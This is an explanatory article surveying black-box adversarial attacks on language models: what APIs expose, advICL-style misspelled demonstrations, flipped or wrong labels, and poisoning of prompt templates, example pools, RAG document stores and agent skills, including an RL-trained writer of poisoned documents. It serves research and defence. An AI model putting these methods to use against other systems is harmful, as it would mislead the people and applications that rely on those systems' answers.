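# Black-box attacks on large language models: altered examples, misleading prompts, attacker models and table edits

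## What can an attacker see and change through a model's API?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A black-box attack tries to get a wrong answer from the model, or an answer it would normally refuse to give, by changing only the input text, not the weights. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to work from 2013 on machine learning systems that reliably made mistakes on slightly altered inputs, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. It adds that defences for those systems tended to fail once attackers adapted to them.

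### What goes into the model

The text a model receives is its prompt. Prompts usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), in which a program sends a request in a fixed format to the company that runs the model and receives a reply. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such API, describes a request built around a list of messages. Developer messages contain the application builder's instructions, user messages contain what the end user typed, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. Because the caller supplies the whole list, they can include assistant messages that the model never wrote.

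How much of the prompt an attacker controls depends on their access to the model. Someone with an API account writes the whole prompt, while someone typing into a shop's chat window writes only the user messages. Some attackers never call the model. Shayegani and colleagues give the example of a seller who plants text on a product page, knowing that a customer's browser assistant will read the page and may then recommend the product. The seller changes part of the prompt without seeing any of the model's replies.

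Now take an application that sorts film reviews. Its prompt might look like this:

> Review: "Two hours I will never get back." Label: negative
> Review: "Warm, funny and beautifully shot." Label: positive
> Review: "A slow start, but the final hour is superb." Label:

The two labelled reviews are demonstrations, worked examples placed before the real question. The model infers from them that it should answer with one word describing the reviewer's opinion. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the demonstrations have no effect on a new request that leaves them out. Demonstrations serve some of the same purpose as training data, but anyone who can edit the prompt can change them.

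### What comes out

Before it writes "positive", the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only two tokens matter for the third review, "positive" with a logit of 2.0 and "negative" with a logit of 0. The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12. APIs that return scores usually give the natural logarithm of the probability, here −0.13 and −2.13. These differ by 2.0, just as the logits do, so an attacker who has the log probabilities knows the logits up to an added constant.

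Suppose next that the attacker changes "superb" to "fine", and the logit for "positive" drops to 1.2. Its probability is now 0.77. The label is still "positive", so an attacker who sees only the label learns very little. An attacker who also sees the scores knows how much the edit lowered the score for "positive", and can keep it and look for another.

| Level of access | What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute |
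|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The whole model | How every part of the input should change to make a chosen answer likelier |
| Score access | The answer and its probabilities | The size and direction of each edit's effect, at one call per edit |
| Text-only access | The answer | Whether the answer changed; probabilities only by repeating the call and counting |

An attacker with access to a model's weights, which Shayegani and colleagues call white-box access, can calculate the exact gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to its input. An attacker without the weights can build a substitute model from the target model's answers and hope that attacks on the substitute also work on the target. Shayegani and colleagues present this as the only option, but *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), lists several others, including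 genetic and random search, gradients estimated from repeated queries, and a second language model that writes the inputs.

Counting is slow, though, because an attacker without scores has to send each version of the review about a hundred times to detect the drop from 0.88 to 0.77. Even then, the difference is only about twice its standard error.

Papers use the term "black-box" loosely, and many attacks called black-box need access to scores. Hong and colleagues define black-box access strictly, as inputs and outputs only, and use "gray-box" for an attacker who also gets signals such as log probabilities. Yet in their own classification, attacks that exploit log probabilities appear under the black-box heading, with a note that the setting is really gray-box. Anyone who wants to know whether a "black-box" method would run against a given product has to check what the method reads from each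 reply.

### What the commercial APIs return in 2026

For the most part, the leading companies no longer give scores for their strongest models, if they ever did.

According to OpenAI's reference page, a caller can request log probabilities and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but support varies by model. OpenAI's recent models reason in hidden text before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model returns log probabilities only when the effort is set to "none", and the request fails at any other setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same restriction. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", so according to the documentation a caller can still get their log probabilities, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer it. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models adds that GPT-6.2 Astra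 and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none" either, so their log probabilities are also unavailable if the same restriction applies to them.

Developers can get less than the documentation describes. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested the models got a score for the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. For an attacker targeting film review classification, the single score would be nearly enough, because most of the probability that "positive" loses goes to "negative". With a hundred possible labels, the attacker would not know which label was second most likely.

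Anthropic offers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always returns an empty field for them.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer later reported, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that calls requesting them from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked whether this was a bug. The answer was that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X generation no longer returns log probabilities. This was a forum reply, which counts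 for less than official documentation, but it fits the error message. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Logit bias and temperature also affect what an attacker can work out. Logit bias lets a caller of OpenAI's chat interface add a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit. If a model always picks its top token, an attacker can raise the bias on "negative" little by little until the label flips. In the example, it flips just past 2.0, which reveals the hidden gap between the logits. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores this setting. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 through the compatibility layer, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting from GPT-6 requests unless reasoning effort is "none". When an attacker can't ask for the least random answer, the same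 prompt can produce different labels on different calls, so one changed label is weak evidence that an edit to the prompt caused the change.

Restricting what an API returns doesn't protect a model whose developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model can get its scores and gradients. Attackers can therefore still run score-based attacks on open models. The remaining question is whether an input found this way also works on a closed model.

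### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is one that somebody has built to make a model fail. Nearly every such attack has a goal, a limit on the change and a search procedure. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input and $y$ for its correct answer. The attacker looks for a new input $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

using at most $Q$ calls to the model. Here $d$ measures how far the new input is from the old one, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and $Q$ is the query budget. This goal is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack wants one answer in particular, so the condition becomes $f(x') = t$ for a chosen $t$.

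The limit on changes is meant to keep the correct label the same. If the attacker replaces "superb" with "dreadful" and the label turns negative, the model is right and the attack hasn't exposed an error. Researchers therefore cap the number of characters that may change, or require that a replacement word keep the meaning, or that a new table entry be of the same type as the old one.

In a simple search, an attacker who can see scores deletes each word of the review in turn and records the probability of "positive". The review has nine words, so this takes nine calls, plus one for the unedited text. The attacker then tries substitutes for the word whose deletion changed the probability most. An attacker who sees only the output text may well get "positive" from all ten calls, which wouldn't show which word to replace first.

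### Four families of attack

In-context attacks change the demonstrations, the worked examples in the prompt, and leave the review being classified as it was. The attacker can swap the examples' labels, add new examples, choose misleading ones or, as in the published attack advICL, make small edits to their wording. If the prompt contains two very positive reviews labelled "negative", the model may apply the same reversed labels to the review it is classifying.

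In an induced attack, the attacker misleads the model through the framing of the question. The attacker might put a sentence before the review claiming that critics agree this director has never made a good film, and then ask for the label. The review still praises the film, so if the model answers "negative" where it would have answered "positive" to the plain question, the framing has induced the error.

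LLM-assisted attacks use another language model for some of the work. This attacker model rewords the review, the target labels the new version, and the attacker model receives the label and tries again. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024) describes PAIR, a well-known loop of this kind that often succeeds in under twenty queries. PAIR is meant to get past a model's refusals, but the loop is the same for film reviews. An attacker model can also search for altered demonstrations or misleading framings, so a single attack can belong to two families.

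Tabular attacks edit a table that the model reads. In column type annotation, for example, the model names the kind of thing a column holds, so it should label a column listing Serena Williams, Lionel Messi, Usain Bolt and Simone Biles "athlete". In an entity swap, the attacker replaces some of the names with those of other athletes. The correct label is still "athlete", so if the model's label changes, its original answer depended on the particular names. Other tabular attacks alter the headers, the order of the rows or the labelled rows that serve as demonstrations.

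### Wrong answers and withheld answers

The failures described so far are wrong answers to ordinary tasks. Much of the literature instead studies jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to give answers its safety training should have made it withhold. Shayegani and colleagues list degrading a model's performance and breaking its alignment as separate goals, but papers and surveys often call both "adversarial attacks" and report them with the same statistic.

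Attacks on review labellers and jailbreaks differ in who is harmed and in what the attacker may change. A mislabelled review harms the people who rely on the labels. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and gets what he asked for, and any harm falls on someone outside the conversation. An attack on a labeller must leave the correct label unchanged, whereas a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request as long as the reply contains the forbidden content.

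Checking whether an attack succeeded is also harder when the request is harmful. A film review has a label before the attack begins, so a program can compare the model's output with that label. A reply to a harmful request has no such label, so a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) has to decide whether it counts as a success.

Some cases are hard to place in either category. Shayegani and colleagues imagine a programmer who accidentally gives her coding assistant an adversarial example, which causes it to write code with a hidden security hole. Because her request was innocent and the code is wrong, this is a failure at an ordinary task, though a far more harmful one than mislabelling a review.

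### Counting successes

The usual statistic is the attack success rate. For a model that assigns labels, it is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs the model got right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{inputs the model got right before the attack}}$$

If a model labels 100 reviews and gets 80 right, its clean accuracy is 80%. Suppose an attacker then edits those 80 reviews and 20 of the labels become wrong. The attack success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, and accuracy under attack is 60%. A paper that divided by all 100 reviews would report a success rate of 20% for the same experiment.

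A model can label the same review differently from one query to the next. If the researcher sends the 80 unedited reviews a second time and 8 labels come out wrong by chance, the researcher cannot attribute all 20 changes to the edits, and the headline figure does not show this.

For withheld answers, the rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. This rate depends heavily on how a paper defines an attempt. An attack that works one time in ten on a single try will work at least once in twenty independent tries about 88% of the time, so a paper that allows twenty calls per request can report 88% for an attack that would score 10% with one call.

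Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate describes the whole set-up, not just the attack. The set-up includes the target model, the attack's configuration, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. In their tests, with 11 target models, 20 attacks and 100 harmful requests, one automated judge could give different verdicts on the same reply depending on how the researchers had described the forbidden behaviour to it. They also found that some low success rates had nothing to do with safety. Certain attacks disguise a request, for example by putting it into a code, and a weak target may fail to work out what it means. The judge then records a failed attack, and the model looks safe because it didn't understand the request.

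## How do small edits to the examples in a prompt change the answer?

Developers often place the same set of demonstrations before every question, so changing them can affect many answers. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack called advICL that edits only the text of the demonstrations, leaving their labels, the instruction and the question unchanged.

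### How advICL finds its edits

Wang and colleagues write everything that comes before the question as a set:

$$C = \{I,\ s(x_1, y_1),\ \dots,\ s(x_N, y_N)\}$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $x_i$ is the input in the $i$-th demonstration (a film review, say), $y_i$ is its label, and $s$ is the template that formats the input and label. The model receives $C$ and then the question $x_{test}$, in the same template with the label left blank. Its answer is the allowed label with the highest logit.

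The attacker makes a small change $\delta_i$ to each input and looks for the changes that leave the true label $y_{test}$ with the lowest probability:

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} P\big(y_{test} \mid C_\delta,\ x_{test}\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \cos\big(e(x_i),\ e(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \ge 0.8 \ \text{ for every } i$$

$C_\delta$ is the same set with the edited inputs. The function $e$ is the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The cosine between an edited demonstration and its original must be at least 0.8.

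Each demonstration has its own limit because, with a single limit on the whole prompt, an attacker could garble one of eight demonstrations and the prompt would still look much the same. Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of limit on film reviews with eight demonstrations and had people check the successful attacks. The checkers found 90% of the attacks coherent, grammatical and fluent with separate limits, and 74% with a single limit.

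The search itself is greedy, meaning that it takes the best edit available at each step and never reconsiders:

1. Delete each word in the demonstrations in turn and record how far the true label's score falls. Rank the words by that fall.
2. Take the top word and try four kinds of edit: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word.
3. Keep the version that lowers the true label's score most, as long as the demonstration stays within the limit.
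4. Stop if the model's answer is now wrong. Otherwise move to the next word on the list.

The search skips very common words and never edits the same word twice, but it has no limit on how many words it can edit. Wang and colleagues call the setting black-box, but the search needs access to the model's logits because its first three steps all depend on them.

### A film-review example

The prompt from the previous section has two labeled examples, "Two hours I will never get back." (negative) and "Warm, funny and beautifully shot." (positive). The model must label "A slow start, but the final hour is superb." The probabilities below are invented.

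| Stage | What the attacker does | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sends the prompt unchanged | 0.88 |
| Ranking | Deletes each of the 12 words in the demonstrations in turn | 0.79 without "beautifully", 0.82 without "funny", higher for the rest |
| First edit | Tries four versions of "beautifully" and keeps "beuatifully" | 0.63 |
| Second edit | Tries four versions of "funny" and keeps "fnuny" | 0.46 |

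The model now answers "negative". The attacker has made 21 calls: one at the start, 12 for the ranking and eight for the edits. Anyone reading the prompt would see two typos in a review that still has the right label, and nothing wrong with the review the model misclassified.

Longer prompts take more calls to attack. With eight demonstrations of 20 words each, the ranking alone takes up to 160 calls, and the attacker has to start again for each new question. Wang and colleagues list the running time as a limitation.

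In one real case from the paper, LLaMA-7B had to sort an encyclopedia entry on the English footballer David Brightwell into one of 14 categories. When the example entries in the prompt were unaltered, it answered "athlete" with a probability of 89%. The attack then made a few edits to those examples, including changing "River" to "Rievr" in one about a tributary in Romania. The model's answer changed to "artist", with a probability of 48%.

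### What the attack did to accuracy

The experiments used GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on chatbot conversations. There were four datasets. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and RTE whether one sentence follows from another. TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they want, such as a number or a place, and DBpedia is the encyclopedia task. Each prompt had one, four or eight demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, and Wang and colleagues averaged over five draws. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

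| Dataset | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | Success rate with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 71.0% → 28.8% | 78.4% → 6.8% | 77.8% → 1.8% | 97.72% |
| SST-2 | 69.0% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 45.8% | 92.2% → 40.2% | 56.42% |
| TREC | 53.4% → 31.0% | 51.0% → 11.0% | 58.4% → 5.4% | 90.75% |
| RTE | 73.4% → 16.4% | 59.0% → 0.2% | 61.8% → 0.0% | 100.00% |

The success rates can be calculated from the accuracies because the attack targets only questions the model had answered correctly. On DBpedia with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 1.8%, a loss of 76.0 points and a success rate of 97.7% (76.0/77.8). On SST-2, accuracy fell by 52.0 points from 92.2%, a success rate of 56.4%. Differences from the reported rates in the second decimal place probably come from rounding and from averaging over the five draws.

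The attack could bring accuracy on RTE down to zero, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because it searches separately for each question and stops only when the answer is wrong or the search runs out. The figure therefore describes the worst case for each question. LLaMA-7B was also weak on RTE before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 61.8% on a two-way choice, so it probably favored many of its right answers only narrowly, and a small edit could change them. On SST-2, where its clean accuracy was 92.2%, the attack failed on more than two-fifths of the questions. Even without an attack, Vicuna-7B's accuracy on DBpedia fell from 77.2% with one demonstration to 41.4% with eight.

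The layout of the prompt mattered too. Wang and colleagues repeated the SST-2 test with a bare template, which gave each sentence and its label without the words "Review" and "Sentiment". The success rate on LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations rose from 56% to 87%.

### One altered set for many questions

As described so far, advICL needs to know the question in advance. An attacker who plants examples in a store that an application later draws on doesn't know it, and needs a set of demonstrations that will spoil questions nobody has asked yet. Transferable-advICL looks for one:

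1. Pick 15 questions that the model answers correctly with the original demonstrations, and shuffle them.
2. Run advICL against the first question, undoing any edit that takes a demonstration too far from its previous version or from the original.
3. Try the new demonstrations on all 15 questions. Keep them if they spoil more answers than the best set so far, and otherwise go back to that set.
4. Do the same for the remaining questions, then reshuffle and repeat, for three rounds in all.

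The third step contributes most to making the result general, because it discards edits that work on only one question. Wang and colleagues found that using a larger sample of questions made the attack stronger and more consistent, while rounds after the third added little.

They then tested the finished sets of demonstrations on new questions. On DBpedia with eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy fell from 78.55% to 21.74%, a transfer success rate (the drop divided by the original accuracy) of 72.32%. Demonstrations that plain advICL had edited for a different question lowered accuracy only to 52.66%, a transfer success rate of 32.96%. On SST-2 with one demonstration, plain advICL's edits raised accuracy on new questions from 66.60% to 72.02%.

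The attack worked best on DBpedia. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, the transferable version reduced accuracy from 93.65% to 55.30%, not much better than guessing, but on RTE it reduced accuracy only from 63.89% to 57.72%. All of these tests used LLaMA-7B both to build the demonstrations and to evaluate them, so they show that the attack transfers between questions but don't test whether it transfers to another model.

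### Suffixes found with gradients

A second method adds words to the examples without changing the original ones. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) append a short suffix, such as "NULL" or "Remove", to each demonstration. The attack is targeted, and in the film-review tests it is meant to make the model answer "positive" whatever the review says. Papers that cite the 2023 version usually credit it to Qiang and colleagues, but a 2025 revision with newer models lists Zhou first.

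| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Work out which tokens, at each place in each suffix, would most raise the probability of "positive" | Gradients, and so the weights |
| Draw a random batch from the best candidates | Nothing more |
| Try each candidate in the prompt, keep the best, and repeat from the top | Scores |
| Put the finished suffixes into a prompt | The ability to edit the demonstrations |

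This isn't a black-box attack because of the first step. Zhou and colleagues describe the attacker as someone who publishes a model and so has full access to it. Using the gradients greatly reduces the amount of searching. Two training questions were enough to learn the suffixes for film reviews.

On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly labelled 81.0% of the negative reviews before the attack and none after it. With two demonstrations, its accuracy on negative reviews fell only from 86.0% to 73.4%.

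Zhou and colleagues also ran attacks that don't use gradients, one of them modelled on advICL, and these results are more useful for judging black-box attacks. With eight demonstrations, the advICL-style attack cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 8.8%. It hardly worked against the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose average accuracy over positive and negative reviews fell from 89.2% to 84.7%. A plain search through the vocabulary, guided by scores, brought LLaMA-13B down to 0% on negative reviews. It did not reduce LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy with eight demonstrations, but with two it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 53.0%.

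This isn't an exact rerun of advICL, since the imitation used only neighbouring-key typos, and researchers proposing a rival attack have little reason to tune the old one. Even so, it suggests that the 2023 figures overstate the effect of misspelled demonstrations on later models of about the same size.

In *BAM-ICL* (2025), Chu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether edits built on one model also work on another. Their attack also uses gradients, and it swaps words in the demonstrations for close neighbours. They built the demonstrations on a model from OPT, an older open family from Meta, and sent them to DeepSeek's chat API, which ran the V3 model. They report a similar success rate on V3.

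### Do more demonstrations make a model easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning gets less robust as the number of demonstrations grows. Their attack success rates rise from one demonstration to eight for all three models and all four datasets, but the conclusion has two problems.

One explanation for the higher attack success rate is that clean accuracy also rose, leaving more correct answers that the attack could change. On SST-2, the success rate against LLaMA-7B rose from 41.90% with one demonstration to 56.42% with eight, while accuracy under attack stayed roughly flat, at 40.0% with one demonstration, 45.8% with four and 40.2% with eight. Going from one demonstration to eight would have added 23 points of clean accuracy without reducing accuracy under attack. Higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the results on the other three datasets, where accuracy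 under attack fell steeply.

More seriously, each added demonstration also gives the attacker more text to edit. advICL applies a similarity limit to each demonstration but has no overall cap, so eight demonstrations allow about eight times as much editing as one. The transferable attack's success rate doesn't rise steadily as demonstrations are added, and on RTE it fell from 20.05% to 13.83% and then 9.66%.

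To separate the two explanations, a study would have to hold the number of edits fixed and vary the number of demonstrations. Chu and colleagues come closest, reporting success rates on SST-2 for one, two or three changed tokens with four or eight demonstrations. If the count is per demonstration, as their stated limit of three per demonstration suggests, two changes in each of four demonstrations and one change in each of eight both make eight edits. OPT gave the wrong answer 75% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second, and GPT2-XL 63% and 73%. If the count covers the whole prompt, the gap is wider. With a single changed token, OPT gave the wrong answer 61% of the time with four demonstrations and 78% with eight. On either reading, extra demonstrations didn't weaken the attack. But these rates are weak evidence, because they are far above the 37% to 53% that the same attack achieved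 in the paper's main SST-2 results, and the main text doesn't explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues, however, tested a defence that made the prompt longer and the model more robust. They left four suffixed demonstrations unchanged and added a few clean ones in front. The attack had cut LLaMA-13B's accuracy on negative reviews from 88.0% to 13.4%, and the clean demonstrations raised it to 68.4%. LLaMA-3.1-8B recovered from 8.2% to 41.8%. The attacker hadn't planned for the extra demonstrations, though, and an attacker who expected them might have found suffixes that still worked.

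Together, the results support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues make. Demonstrations add to the risk if an attacker can edit them, but seem to reduce it otherwise.

### What a model takes from its demonstrations

Surprisingly, spelling mistakes can matter even when every label is correct. This may be partly because models rely on labels less than one would expect. Min and colleagues (2022) gave demonstrations random labels and found that accuracy barely fell. According to *In-Context Fixation* (2026), this suggests that models depend more on the demonstrations' format than on the labels' content. If so, the wording of the inputs has more influence than it would if the inputs served only to carry labels, and an attacker may be able to change the answer by editing the wording alone.

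*In-Context Fixation* tested six models with up to 8 billion weights and found that accuracy fell to 12% or less when every example in the prompt had the same label. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words. On this account, a model picks its answer from the labels in the examples, and random labels do little harm because the right answer is still among them.

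In a very simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in-context learning amounts to fitting a line to the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that changing a single token can hijack such a model, much as one outlier can shift a fitted line. Small GPT-2-style models trained on the same kind of numerical task were also vulnerable, though training on altered examples made them more robust. It is unclear how far these results apply to large models given film reviews.

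Flipping labels is harsher than randomising them, because flipped labels consistently teach the reverse of the truth, while random labels are sometimes right. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks. The model averaged 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. The flipped labels hurt performance, but the model didn't fully adopt them, since a model that had learned the reversal would score far below 50% on a two-label task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that in-context learning performed poorly with flipped labels on a navigation puzzle, while models whose weights had been trained on the flipped task did much better.

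*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) flipped up to half of the labels in the prompt's examples for 21 older models. Among models that could do the task in the first place, those with more capacity tolerated a larger share of flipped labels. There were exceptions to this trend, such as a Cerebras model with 590 million weights that tolerated 30%, while a deeper one with 1.3 billion tolerated only 20%. Wei and colleagues (2023) had shown that larger models can learn a new pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt, according to the summary in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). That ability should make larger models easier to mislead with flipped labels, so the trend in *Bigger Is Safer* is unexpected.

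Both findings make sense if larger models follow the demonstrations more closely. Such a model would follow the majority of the labels, so it would answer correctly when only a minority are wrong and incorrectly when all of them are.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the advICL experiments are at least three years old and very small by current standards. The 2026 studies of newer models measure how sensitive those models are to changed demonstrations. They don't run advICL's search, so they don't show how well the models resist an attacker who optimises the changes.

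Qiu and colleagues changed demonstrations while keeping them correct. On SST-2, they negated positive sentences, such as one calling a film wonderful, and changed the labels to negative. They varied how many of the 32 demonstrations in the prompt were altered. With all 32 altered, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed, though smaller models in those families lost some. Replacing demonstrations with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, lowered accuracy only slightly, so confusion about the task doesn't fully explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues think a prompt full of negations leads the model to treat ordinary sentences as if they were negated too.

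Reasoning tasks gave a similar ranking. Adding irrelevant facts to all eight demonstrations and reordering the premises lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on hard logic puzzles from 57.8% to 51.9%, but Gemma-4-31B's only from 85.9% to 84.6%. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of failure, in which true statements in the prompt lead to a false answer, and found that deeper models resist it better.

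The position of altered demonstrations in a prompt can matter as much as how many there are. When Qiu and colleagues altered 28 of 32 demonstrations, LLaMA-2-7B scored 72.9% when the altered ones were scattered at random and 58.1% when they were nearest the question. LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring lowest (85.2%) when the altered demonstrations came first.

Size protects less against wrong labels, at least when the demonstrations closely resemble the question. Bodner (2026) tested commercial decision models, which are built to choose among listed answers and give each one a probability, in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*. Before each question, a program searched a pool of labelled examples and put up to 20 of the most similar ones into the prompt. Bodner then gave 30% of the pool wrong but plausible labels, each drawn from the three categories nearest to the true one.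 A model called Jev lost 7.0 points of accuracy, and six others lost between 4.4 and 29.0 points, or 12.6 on average. Four of the six ended up well below their accuracy with no examples.

OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was tested as an ordinary chat model on one dataset, which involved choosing the right tool for a request. Good examples raised its accuracy by 12.2 points, and the mislabelled pool removed 11.7 points, nearly all of that gain. This fits poorly with the idea that labels hardly matter. The labels probably mattered here because the examples closely resembled the question, so the model could mostly copy their labels, whereas randomly chosen examples offer less to copy.

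In one of Bodner's illustrations, Jev put a bank customer's question in the wrong category when the prompt had no examples. When the prompt included three similar questions with correct labels, Jev chose the right category with a probability of 99%. When the same three questions had wrong labels, it chose a different wrong category with a probability of 82%.

Bodner took prompts with three correct examples and either deleted the examples or gave them wrong labels. Deleting them lowered scores by 13.1 points less on average than mislabeling them, so most of the harm came from the false labels rather than the loss of correct examples. Wrong labels that all named the same category lowered scores by 13.2 points more than wrong labels spread over several, so an attacker who can add only a few false labels would do best to use the same one each time.

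A fixed rule produced the errors in these pools, and a deliberate attacker could presumably choose more damaging ones. Bodner is a single independent researcher who used AI agents to run the analyses, and the result for gpt-6-luna rests on one dataset. The mislabelled pool made every model in the study perform worse, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size varies a lot between models.

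A newer version of a model can be more vulnerable to wrong labels in the examples. They lowered Jev 1.14's score by 3.7 points more than Jev 1.13's on the same questions. On a set of Scottish lease clauses, Perplexity's Decider Flash scored 98.9% with no examples, 28.0% with three correctly labelled examples, and 96.9% when the same three had the wrong labels. Bodner has no explanation for this result.

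## How could poisoned examples reach a prompt, and what filters them out?

An attack such as advICL matters only if the attacker can change the examples in somebody else's prompt. An attacker without direct access to it has to tamper with a source the application copies from, such as a shared template, a pool of labelled examples, a collection of documents or an agent's notes on earlier work.

### Four routes into a prompt

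Developers share prompt templates, and some templates include demonstrations. Anyone who publishes a template, or can edit one that others use, controls part of every prompt built from it. The victims are the developers who adopt the template and everyone who relies on their applications. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists shared templates as a setting where users may not fully control the demonstrations. The model publisher in the attack by Zhou and colleagues could likewise put altered demonstrations where users can't see them.

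Other applications keep a pool of labelled examples and retrieve the ones most similar to each new question. To poison the pool, an attacker has to add entries or change their labels. A shop that adds customers' corrections to its pool lets any customer do this. A poisoned entry enters the prompt only when somebody asks a similar question, so an attacker can corrupt the labels for one product's reviews and leave the rest alone. Bodner's mislabelled pools caused damage through this kind of retrieval.

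In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. These passages are evidence rather than worked examples, but they also reach the model through the prompt. The attacker has to get a document into the store and make it rank high enough for the program to retrieve it. If the store is the open web, the attacker can publish a page and push it up the search results, as Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Anyone who asks the targeted question may then get a false answer. Some attackers instead plant documents that make the model refuse to answer.

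Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, provide another route. Some agents keep records of completed tasks and condense them into written instructions, called skills, for later use. An attacker who can influence the records can influence the skills, and so harm whoever gives the agent later tasks, possibly long after the attack.

### Poisoned documents in question answering

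*RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can only add documents to the store and chat with the system. The attacker sees only the system's answers and doesn't know which model or search method it uses.

The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and a small language model writes a document to support that answer. The attacker adds the document to the store, asks the question and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model to write more documents like the ones that worked.

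At first almost every document fails, so the small model has little to learn from. Lv and colleagues therefore also reward documents that share words with the question and contain the wrong answer. In a test on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, removing this extra reward cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 72% to 9%.

The comparison below is with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that puts the target question in front of each false passage. Each attack added one document per question, and the target system combined several search methods.

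| Target model | Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG / RIPRAG | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG / RIPRAG | MS MARCO: PoisonedRAG / RIPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 29% / 94% | 53% / 100% | 26% / 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% / 76% | 55% / 94% | 22% / 76% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 39% / 62% | 59% / 86% | 41% / 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 23% / 52% | 39% / 55% | 15% / 49% |

The small model learned other tactics besides stating falsehoods. One of its documents gave the correct birth years of two authors, 1859 and 1933, but concluded that the one born in 1933 was born first. The document opened with text about which answer the question should produce, so it worked partly as an instruction to the target model.

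Lv and colleagues estimate that the training behind these success rates takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of adding documents and asking questions, which an operator might well notice. A document store that outsiders can't write to would stop the attack.

Rewording the question before the search helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate from 94% to 76% on Natural Questions with GLM4-9B. Searching with a draft answer instead of the question, a method called HyDE, lowered it to 58%.

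### Skills learned from correct work

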